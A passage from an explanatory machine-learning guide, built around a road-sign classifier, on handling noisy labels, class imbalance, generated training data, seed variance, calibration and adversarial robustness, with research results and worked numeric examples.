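A few hundred checked labels make it possible to assess a network by more than its own losses. Bakhshi Germi uses them for data recalibration, a method he developed with Rahtu to deal with image-dependent noise. The method trains a network on the current labels, keeps the version that does best on a small, correctly labelled validation set, and uses that version to correct the training labels before repeating the cycle. If a round of corrections makes the network worse, the clean validation set can reveal it. If only noisy labels are used to assess the network, it may appear to improve as it memorises more of them.

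The clean set should contain every class and the difficult photographs, because the method cannot detect harm to kinds of images that the set lacks. The set's size also limits how precisely the method can compare networks. At 95% accuracy, 500 photographs give a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the choice between two similar networks is partly luck. Checking 500 photographs takes the road-sign builder about two hours. She should not use her test photographs as the clean set, because the method would then choose networks by their test scores.

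### Newer methods

Jo-SNC, by Sun and colleagues, is one of several methods from 2026 that address the weaknesses above. It replaces the unbounded loss with a measure of disagreement between prediction and label that runs from 0 to 1. This lets it compare images across batches with a threshold for each class, without an extra pass through the data. It also accepts an image as correctly labelled if its ten nearest neighbours share its label and most of them appear to be labelled correctly too. If the predictions for two altered copies of a suspicious image differ strongly, the method treats the image as belonging to no known class and trains the network only on which classes it does not belong to.

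This last feature suits pictures from web searches, which often show something unrelated to the search. On three sets of web images of aircraft, birds and cars, Jo-SNC averaged 87.1%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training and 80.4% for both Co-teaching and DivideMix. On Animal-10N, where about 8% of labels are wrong, it scored 86.2%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary training. Selection works much better here than on the medical images, perhaps because an irrelevant web picture is easier to spot than a doubtful diagnosis. However, Jo-SNC has many settings, and Sun and colleagues chose several separately for each dataset.

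Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, add a single number per training image, a trust value $\alpha_i$ that starts at 1. The training target is a blend of the label and the network's own prediction:

$$q_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,p_i+\alpha_i\,e_{y_i}$$

where $e_{y_i}$ gives the labelled class a probability of 1. The loss pushes trust down when the cross-entropy of the label exceeds the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the network is. The stop sign with a probability of 0.94 has an entropy of 0.34. The label "stop" has a loss of 0.06, so its trust rises, while "give way" has a loss of 5.06, so its trust falls. After five epochs, the method sorts the images into three groups by trust and relabels only the lowest. Images in the middle group keep their labels, which protects difficult cases.

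Moturu and colleagues tested LiNC on ten medical datasets. With half the labels wrong, LiNC raised average accuracy at the end of training from 58.8% to 80.2%. At the best epoch, chosen with the test labels, it raised accuracy only from 81.9% to 83.8%, so LiNC again helped mostly by limiting late memorisation. They tested only symmetric noise, the easiest kind for this method.

In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a term to an existing loss. The term uses each image's margin, which is the probability of the labelled class minus the highest probability among the other classes. It rewards larger margins but gives less weight to images with the lowest margins in the batch. With 20% of labels wrong, adding the term raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average and by at most 3.4, across three datasets and four losses. The method doesn't require knowing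 the noise rate or transition matrix, but the researchers tuned its two settings on validation data.

Their baseline for human labelling errors may be more useful to most builders than the new term. It trains only a final layer on the fixed features of DINOv2, a large pretrained network. With about 40% of the labels wrong, it scored 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.2% on CIFAR-100, and adding the new term raised these to 97.2% and 84.0%. On the same noisy labels, α-MAE with networks trained from scratch had reached 81.3% and 59.4%. Most of the improvement over α-MAE comes from the pretrained features, but the small final layer also helps because it has too few weights to memorise many wrong labels one by one.

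### Choosing a method

Before trying anything else, a builder should train a final layer on pretrained features, or train the whole network and stop early. A more complicated method has to beat that result on correctly labelled images, class by class. Which one to try depends on the errors:

| Noise | Correct labels available | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| A few per cent left after an audit | A test set | Ordinary training with early stopping, or SCE |
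| Class-dependent, with stable confusions | About 200 checked images per class | Forward correction with early stopping |
| 20% to 50%, scattered, classes of similar size | A checked sample to estimate the rate | Co-teaching |
| The same, with an unknown rate or many irrelevant images | A test set | DivideMix or Jo-SNC |
| Any rate, with very unequal classes | A test set with enough images of the rare classes | SCE or CDR; selection only with a threshold for each class |
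| Image-dependent, with plausible wrong labels | Several hundred checked images besides the test set | Data recalibration |
| Wrong labels outnumber correct ones in some class | Few or none | Relabel that class before training |

Once she has finished her audit, the person building the road-sign classifier belongs in the first row of the table. If she has a few more hours for labels, having a second person check the distant and half-hidden signs is likely to help more than training a second network.

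## Too few training images and unequal classes

The sixth claim on the road-sign builder's list was that she has enough photographs of each class in each of its forms. Her 20,000 photographs may be plenty for ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on new photographs like the training ones. They may still be too few for a classifier to withstand deliberately altered images, or to learn a sign that appears in only 80 of the photographs.

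### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a dataset can be large enough for almost perfect ordinary accuracy and still too small for any method to produce a classifier that withstands attack. Their main model has two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an image is a list of $d$ numbers:

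$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

Each image is a class pattern $\theta^*$, or its negative, plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry. The pattern has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. An attacker may change every entry by up to $\varepsilon$. With $c$, $c'$ and $c''$ as fixed constants, the results are:

- **Ordinary learning.** If $\sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$, one labelled image is enough. The builder sets $\hat w=yx$ for that image and classifies new images by the sign of $\hat w^\top x$. With high probability, the error is at most 1%.
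- **Robust learning, sufficient data.** Under the same kind of limit on the noise, she averages $y_ix_i$ over $n$ images to get $\hat w$. With high probability, the error under attack is at most 1% if $n\ge c'\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, for $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, one image is still enough.
- **Robust learning, insufficient data.** Suppose $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ and the entries of the pattern come from a standard normal distribution. If $n\le c''\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is close to guessing.

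For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of images needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, while one image is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

An example shows where the gap comes from. Let $d$ be 10,000, let every entry of the pattern be 1 or −1, and let $\sigma$ be 5. One training image gives 10,000 weights, each equal to the correct value plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. Each weight has the right sign only 58% of the time. But the classifier multiplies each weight by the matching pixel and adds up the 10,000 products, so the noise mostly cancels. For an image of class +1, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost never negative.

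The attacker shifts every entry by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so the changes add up and lower the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 lowers the total by about 10,200 and the classifier fails on about half of all images. Averaging four training images halves the noise in each weight. The same attack then lowers the total by only 5,400, and the classifier gets almost every attacked image right. When $\sigma$ grows with $d^{1/4}$, images with 100 times as many entries require ten times as many training images to keep the noise in each weight this low.

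A better algorithm cannot avoid the problem, because with few training images the best estimate of every entry of the pattern stays close to zero. If all the estimates are smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract them from images of one class and add them to images of the other. The two classes then look identical given the information in the training images.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Rounding each entry back to 1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training image is enough for robustness too. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to the network greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs, which are more like road-sign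 photographs than MNIST's digits are.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, which the next section explains. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set even under attack. It got 87% of unaltered test images right but only 47% of attacked ones, the best published result at the time. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy on attacked images did.

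### Which other properties of the data matter

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on how training data affects robustness to adversarial examples. The researchers searched leading conferences and journals and found 4,359 distinct papers. Four of them agreed on criteria using two trial batches of 40 papers, then divided up the rest, with a second reader for doubtful cases. The team kept 71 papers and added 6 from those papers' references, for a total of 77. They excluded work on natural distribution shifts and on poisoned training data.

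| Property | What it means | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Size of the training set | Robustness needs more than ordinary accuracy does |
| Dimension | How many numbers describe each image | More dimensions give an attacker more to exploit |
| Density | How close together the images of a class lie | Adversarial examples are common in sparse regions |
| Separation | How far apart the classes lie | Widely separated classes require larger attacks |
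| Concentration | How fast a set of images grows when it takes in everything nearby | Fast growth limits the robustness of every classifier |
| Labels | Whether they are correct, and how specific they are | Wrong labels do harm, and more specific classes can help |

Concentration means that any set containing a small share of the images grows to a much larger share when it includes all images within the attacker's reach. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of images, and every set of that size grows to at least 40%, the adversarial risk is at least 40%, whatever the training method.

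Xiong and colleagues describe a proof that the gap Schmidt and colleagues found can disappear. For linear classifiers, robust learning needs no extra images when the distance between classes is much larger than the permitted change. Another paper in the survey found that differences in density between classes predicted unequal robustness better than differences in class size did.

According to the survey, most of the papers ran experiments only on images, so their results may not carry over to fields such as malware detection. That matters little for road signs. Most of the papers also vary one property at a time, which matters more here because one change can affect several properties. Shrinking the photographs lowers their dimension, but it can also blur the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from a limit of 80. Many of the proofs assume simple distributions like the Gaussian model above,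 so the builder cannot use their formulas to calculate how many photographs she needs.

### A class with 80 photographs

Suppose 4,000 of the builder's 20,000 photographs show the most common sign, a speed limit, but only 80 show the rarest, a level-crossing warning. Level-crossing signs make up 0.4% of the photographs, so a classifier that never predicts "level crossing" loses 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on a test set with the same proportions. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten signs, it loses 10 points.

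Correcting this would barely lower the average training loss. A network that always gives "level crossing" a probability of 0.004 has a loss of 5.52 on each of the 80 level-crossing photographs, but together they add only 0.022 to the average loss over the full set.

Her random test set of 2,000 photographs contains about 8 level crossings, so accuracy on that class could have a margin of error of 35 points. Ten-fold cross-validation can reduce this margin by using every photograph of a level crossing as a test image once. With 80 test images and 60% accuracy, the margin is about 11 points. She should also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the ten classes, because it gives rare signs the same weight as common ones.

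Class imbalance affects robustness too. Xiong and colleagues report that it makes accuracy under attack harder to achieve, because the classifier favours the larger classes. (The section on shortcuts covers imbalance between groups within a class.)

### How to tell whether more images would help

The builder can estimate the value of more photographs from the ones she has:

1. Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training photographs. Keep the class proportions the same, and make each subset include the smaller ones.
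2. For each size, measure ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the altered images that matter for the job, and accuracy in each class.
3. Plot the results with equal spacing between doublings of the data.
4. Choose a remedy according to which curves are still rising.

The results might look like this, with separate adversarially trained networks for the attacked images:

| Training photographs (invented figures) | Level crossings among them | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on level crossings |
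|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 | 9 | 93% | 31% | 15% |
| 4,500 | 18 | 96% | 37% | 30% |
| 9,000 | 36 | 97% | 43% | 45% |
| 18,000 | 72 | 97% | 49% | 60% |

Ordinary accuracy has levelled off, so someone who checked only that column would stop collecting photographs. Accuracy under attack is still rising by 6 points per doubling, and reaching 61% would take 72,000 photographs if that rate continued. Accuracy on level crossings is rising by 15 points per doubling, and doubling that class takes only 72 more photographs.

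| What the curves show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| One class is weak and still improving | Collect more of that class |
| One class is weak and new images are hard to get | Re-balance the training, then test generated images |
| Accuracy under attack is rising but labels are expensive | Semi-supervised learning on unlabelled footage |
| Every curve is flat | Check labels, conditions and training settings before collecting more of the same |

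Semi-supervised learning here means training a classifier on the labelled images, using it to label new ones, and training again on both. Xiong and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that found unlabelled images can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning in the Gaussian model, though this takes more unlabelled images than labelled ones. Both studies also improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

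This suits the attack problem better than the level-crossing problem, because a classifier that recognises only 60% of level crossings will mislabel many of the rest as more common signs. The footage will also contain signs from outside the ten classes, which she needs to filter out first.

### Re-balancing the classes

Weighting each class by the inverse of its size would make a level crossing count 50 times as much as a speed limit. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) derives a milder weight from the idea that new images increasingly repeat old ones. Suppose a class has room for $N$ distinct images, and the first $n-1$ photographs cover $E_{n-1}$ of them. The next photograph repeats something already covered with probability $E_{n-1}/N$, so the expected coverage is

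$$E_n=1+\beta E_{n-1}=\frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The loss for each photograph gets a weight proportional to $1/E_n$, where $E_n$ is the effective number of photographs in a class of size $n$. If $N$ is 1,000, the effective number is 77 for the 80 photographs of level crossings and 982 for the 4,000 of speed limits, so each level-crossing photograph gets 13 times the weight of a speed-limit photograph. If $N$ is 10,000, it gets 41 times the weight. Nobody knows the true $N$, so practitioners tune $\beta$. As with groups, extra weight has little effect once a network has memorised the rare images.

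Logit adjustment changes the scores instead. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), which dealt with species that had between 5 and 6,472 images, gives two versions. In the version for a classifier that has already finished training, the answer is

$$\arg\max_y\;\big[z_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\big]$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of training images in class $y$ and $\tau$ is a setting, usually near 1. The other version puts the adjustment into the training loss:

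$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j(x)+\tau\log\pi_j}}$$

During training, $\log 0.004$, or about −5.5, is added to the rare class's logit, so the network has to produce higher logits for that class to fit its labels. This term is removed when the classifier is in use.

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains the reason with Bayes' rule. The network's probability for a class is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,\pi_y$, so subtracting $\log\pi_y$ from the log-probability removes the factor $\pi_y$. This is the label-shift correction described earlier, with equal class proportions as the target.

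With $\tau=1$, the classifier labels a photograph that could be either sign "level crossing" as soon as the network gives that class a probability of about 2%. This treats a missed level crossing as 50 times as bad as a missed speed limit. Balanced accuracy should rise, but ordinary accuracy will fall if signs on the road have the same proportions as in training. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 lowers that factor from 50 to about 7, which may be closer to what she wants.

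The adjustment works only under several conditions. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the network's probabilities must match the true ones under the training distribution. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that $p(x\mid y)$ must be the same in training and in use, which is doubtful when a class has so few images that new ones often look different. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that these methods tend to fail when the training proportions are unknown, and that one good version is enough. Fully weighting the classes and also adjusting the logits would correct for the same imbalance twice.

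Neither remedy adds information about what level crossings look like. If all 80 photographs show the sign from the front, the classifier may still miss it from the side.

### What a study of few labels found in 2023

A builder with few labels will usually start from a pretrained network, but the best network on a standard benchmark may not be the best one for her images. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with three kinds of images:

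- ImageNet, with between 1 and about 13 training images per class, tested on the five shifted versions of ImageNet described in the first section.
- iWildCam, photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, with about 1,400 to 26,000 training images, tested on new cameras.
- Camelyon, microscope images with or without tumour tissue, with 3,000 to 30,000 training images, tested on a different hospital.

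The road-sign builder's 20,000 photographs fall within the same range. The table gives accuracy under the new conditions, averaged over the training-set sizes. DINO is a network trained on ImageNet images without their labels.

| Network | ImageNet shifts | New cameras | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, using class names and no training images | 57.4% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, with a new final layer | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
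| DINO, with a new final layer | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

On ImageNet, replacing CLIP's use of the class names with a new layer fitted to a few images halved its accuracy. On the tissue images, CLIP without further training was barely better than guessing, and DINO did best despite its much smaller pretraining set. The differences on the animal photographs were too small to matter.

Singh and colleagues also tested methods meant to improve robustness. They counted a method as successful only if it raised accuracy under the new conditions, and by more than the accuracy under the old conditions would predict. Most methods succeeded on ImageNet but failed on other datasets for at least some training-set sizes. Only WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original CLIP and a fine-tuned copy, worked throughout, although it needed a different setting for the tissue images.

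Newer pretrained networks have replaced all of these. Methods that stay close to the pretrained weights also did better in the later comparison described in the section on conditions of use. The advice that remains most useful is to compare two or three networks on the builder's own shifted images, with and without the class names.

### Training on generated images

A builder with few real photographs could train an image generator on them to make more. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) tests this with four generators, four classifiers and six datasets, using no outside images. The table shows test accuracy with images from one of the paper's diffusion models, VP-SDE, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. The last column shows accuracy when training also includes one conventionally altered copy of each real image, such as a shifted or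 recoloured version.

| Dataset and classifier | Real images only | One generated image per real one | Eight generated images per real one | One altered copy per real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 51.4% | 66.4% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 58.7% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 91.9% | 85.8% |
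| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

Generated images greatly improved the weak classifiers but did not help the strong one. The gains came partly from longer training. Every network made the same number of passes through its data, so adding eight generated images for each real one meant nine times as many training steps. With the same number of steps, altered copies of the real images achieved most of the largest gains without a generator.

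The effect of generated images also depended on the amount of real data. Adding one generated image per real one raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.2% to 86.3% with a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, but lowered it slightly with all of them. Altered copies did better in both cases, at 87.3% and 95.1%. On CIFAR-100, however, generated images helped ConvNeXt-V2 less when there was less real data, raising its accuracy by 2.4 points with a fifth of the training images and by 9.5 points with all of them. The generator learns from the same images as the classifier, so its output also gets worse when there are few of them.

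Kua and Song explain the pattern with an upper bound on how far the classifier's error can exceed the lowest error possible for that type of classifier. With $n$ real images and $\alpha$ generated images per real one, the bound contains these two terms, up to a constant factor:

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}}$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real distribution $P$ and the generated distribution $G$ assign to the same set of images. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Adding generated images increases the first term and decreases the second. Other terms account for the training error, how much one image can change the classifier, and how strongly the generator depends on its training images.

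They estimated a minimum value for the distance by comparing classifiers' errors on real and generated images. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.03 for VP-SDE and 0.77 for the variational autoencoder, a simpler generator whose blurry images gave ConvNeXt-V2 almost no gain when added at one per real image. This fits the bound, since the generator with the smaller estimated distance helped more, but the bound cannot predict the size of the gains. These two terms would shrink overall only if the distance were well below about $1/\sqrt{45{,}000}$, or 0.005. VP-SDE's distance is at least six times that, yet its images raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy by 9 points.

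The most relevant result for the level-crossing sign comes from DermaMNIST, a set of skin images whose rarest class has 72 training images. Adding eight images generated by the diffusion model VP-SDE for each real one raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.4% to 82.8% but lowered the accuracy of the other three classifiers. Images from another diffusion model, DDPM, lowered the accuracy of all four, by up to 5 points, while altered copies of real images raised it for all four. The added images were split evenly between classes, unlike the test set, which complicates the comparison. However, the altered copies had the same even split and still helped.

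A text-to-image generator brings in knowledge from outside the dataset, but a newer one is not necessarily better for training. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers entirely on generated images of 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class and only the class name as the prompt:

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
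|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer generators follow prompts better and produce more polished pictures, but when prompted with only a class name, they tend to show the object in a narrow range of ways, often centred on a plain or blurred background. A classifier can learn these pictures almost perfectly and still fail on real photographs. Their fine texture is also less realistic. Detailed captions made the images more varied and raised accuracy, but they barely improved the texture and had to be written from real photographs.

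Other recent work suggests that a lack of variety limits the value of generated images. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), classifiers trained on images from a generator given only class labels reached at most 68.5% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, well below those trained on real data. Generators guided by features from a pretrained network gave better results. *CLUE* (2025) started from 2,700 real images and trained classifiers on up to 27,000 generated ones, but increasing the number of generated images improved results by only 4.68%. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found limited gains in classifying injuries. Even hand-picked generated images were easier to tell apart by class than real ones, so the classifier learned little from them about difficult cases.

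*Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) reported much better results for locating objects in images. Varying both the prompts and the layouts raised the standard detection score by up to 177% relative to real data alone, and the gains kept growing as the researchers added more varied images. The study covered tasks with limited real data, and its gains may not carry over to classification.

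For the level-crossing sign, the builder could write prompts that vary the weather, distance, angle and background, and check that every generated sign is correct. She should then train one network with the generated images and another with the same number of altered copies of real photographs, for the same number of steps, and test both on real level crossings that neither trained on. The generated images are worth keeping only if the first network does better, and spending a day photographing 80 more level crossings may still help more.

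## Model choice and training settings

The road-sign builder's last claim was that the network, the loss and the training settings suit road signs. Even if her photographs and labels are sound, her classifier can overfit or report too much confidence. The images it receives on the road can also be processed differently from its training images, and it can fail on slightly altered images because it trained only on unaltered ones.

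She should check the image processing first, since an error there distorts every later measurement. Next, she should train with several random seeds to learn how large a difference between two networks must be to exceed random variation. Then she can choose when to stop training and calibrate the weights she keeps. She should consider changing the architecture last, since that means repeating the other checks.

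### Image processing that differs between training and use

The software that turns a photograph into the network's grid of numbers may differ between training and the car. Suppose the training software divides each pixel value by 255, subtracts 0.45 and divides by 0.225. A mid-grey pixel of value 128 becomes 0.23. If the car's software skips the first division, the same pixel becomes 567 and the classifier's answers are useless.

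That error is easy to notice, but others lower accuracy less and look like a distribution shift. Some image libraries store colours in the order red, green, blue and others in the reverse order, so a mix-up turns a red stop sign blue. Two resizing methods can blur small digits differently. If the builder cropped her training photographs tightly and the car sends the classifier a wider view, the sign covers fewer pixels than it did in training.

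To check, she can run 200 image files through both versions of the software and compare the grids, then the logits. Both should match to within rounding error. If they can't be made to match, perhaps because the car's chip uses less precise arithmetic, she should measure accuracy with the car's version. She should also look at a few dozen images exactly as they enter the network during training, which would reveal the mirrored "turn left" signs.

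### Why one training run says little

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, it determines the initial weights, the order of the photographs and any random alterations to them. Suppose the builder trains a network five times, changing only the seed. All five trained networks score about 96% on her dry-weather test photographs, but 71, 74, 78, 80 and 83% on 1,500 rainy ones.

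The mean is 77.2% and the standard deviation is 4.8 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the choice of rainy photographs does not explain the spread. If she had trained only once, she might have reported 71% or 83%, and her results on the dry test set would not have shown that the score could vary this much.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the cause. Training is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

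$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days that person stays infectious. The early data reveal only this difference. With $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, or with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%. A network with millions of weights has far more freedom of this kind.

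D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying the seed and how they initialised the new weights. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation, with each corruption at its strongest level.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
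| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and positions) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted ones. The spread increased much less for brightness and ObjectNet, so a builder can't assume that every shift will produce large differences between her networks.

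Differences between seeds on an ordinary test set, by contrast, are mostly due to chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with one configuration and split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. If each network made its errors independently, with the probability of an error on each image equal to the share of networks that get it wrong, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan found real differences between networks when training was very short and when the test images came from a different distribution, which agrees with the 2020 result.

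The closest recent parallel concerns certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no change up to a given size alters the classifier's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, while certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The spread in accuracy was small by design, because they stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They also checked only 100 images per network, and 28.9 was the largest spread among the perturbation sizes they tried. Even so, it is much larger than the improvements of 2 to 10 points that they collected from 11 papers, none of which reported confidence intervals.

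The effect of the random seed also depends on the network. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on chest X-rays with three additional seeds. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was at most 0.001 for two of the models but 0.014 for a third, CheXWorld, whose new runs averaged 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the original run.

### Seeds with unequal classes and noisy labels

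In *GRAIN* (June 2026), Bui, Yao and Wang measured the variation between ten runs on training sets with classes of unequal size or wrong labels. They tested every network on correctly labelled images with classes of equal size. In the unequal training sets below, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, with the other classes in between.

| Training set | Network | Accuracy |
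|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unequal classes | ViT, pretrained | 69.6% ± 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal classes | ResNet-18 | 36.8% ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | ViT, pretrained | 88.5% ± 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | ResNet-18 | 68.0% ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% of labels wrong | ResNet-18 | 86.5% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels wrong | ResNet-32 | 40.7% ± 2.2 |

Unequal classes alone did not make the results unstable. The pretrained network varied far more than the ResNet-18 on the same data, though it was also far more accurate. With noisy labels, most configurations varied by about a point or less, and the last row is an exception. (The paper also reports results for a ratio of 50 to 1, but they are suspiciously high. A ResNet-18 scored 93% on CIFAR-10, about what it would reach with equal classes.)

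GRAIN, the paper's proposed method, splits each batch into groups, computes a gradient for each, and replaces the plain average of these gradients with their shortest possible weighted average. A small training step using this average does not raise any group's loss. GRAIN cut the standard deviation of the pretrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 2.7 to 0.4 points and raised the mean by one point. For the ResNets, it reduced the variation in only 22 of 32 configurations.

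Because of seed variation, it also takes more evidence to show that one method beats another, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues for medical imaging. With five runs of each method and a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the road-sign builder could not rule out chance as the cause of any difference below about 7 points. Luck may explain part of the lead of the network that scored 83% in the rain, so if she wants to use it, she should test it again on rainy photographs from other days.

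### When to stop training

Overfitting shows when the training loss keeps falling while the loss on validation photographs rises. Her record might look like this:

| Epoch (invented figures) | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 93% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 96% |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 96% |

Over the last 70 epochs, the network became much more confident in its mistakes, which accuracy does not measure. By epoch 100, nearly all the validation loss comes from the 4% of photographs that the network gets wrong. Their average loss is about 6, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.002. Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation result, here epoch 30.

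Stopping training far too early makes accuracy vary more between runs. In Jordan's experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.56 percentage points after 4 epochs and 0.15 after 64, and much of the extra variation came from real differences in accuracy between the trained models.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts $n$ test images into bins by confidence and averages the gap:

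$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose 1,800 of the builder's 2,000 test photographs have an average confidence of 0.99, and the network gets 98% of them right. The other 200 have an average confidence of 0.90, but the network gets only 78% right. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.12, or 0.021. That looks small because most photographs are easy, so she should also examine the bins near the confidence threshold at which the car accepts an answer.

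Classifiers become overconfident because larger logits lower the training loss even when every answer is already right. For the stop sign with a probability of 0.94, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.06 to 0.0004 and raises the confidence to 0.9996, without changing the answer.

Temperature scaling reverses this by dividing all the logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax. The builder picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on validation photographs. A $T$ of 2 would bring 0.9996 back to 0.94. The method takes minutes and leaves accuracy unchanged, because the highest logit stays the highest.

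The right $T$ for dry photographs may be wrong for rainy ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Their calibration was almost identical on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different on a fifth. Seeds can also change calibration without a new camera. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of medical vision-language models, one model's calibration error had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across three seeds. The builder should therefore calibrate the network she will use, and check its calibration separately on rainy photographs.

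### Adversarial training

Ordinary augmentation alters training images in ways the builder chose beforehand. Adversarial training instead searches for the alteration that most harms the current network:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i+\delta)$$

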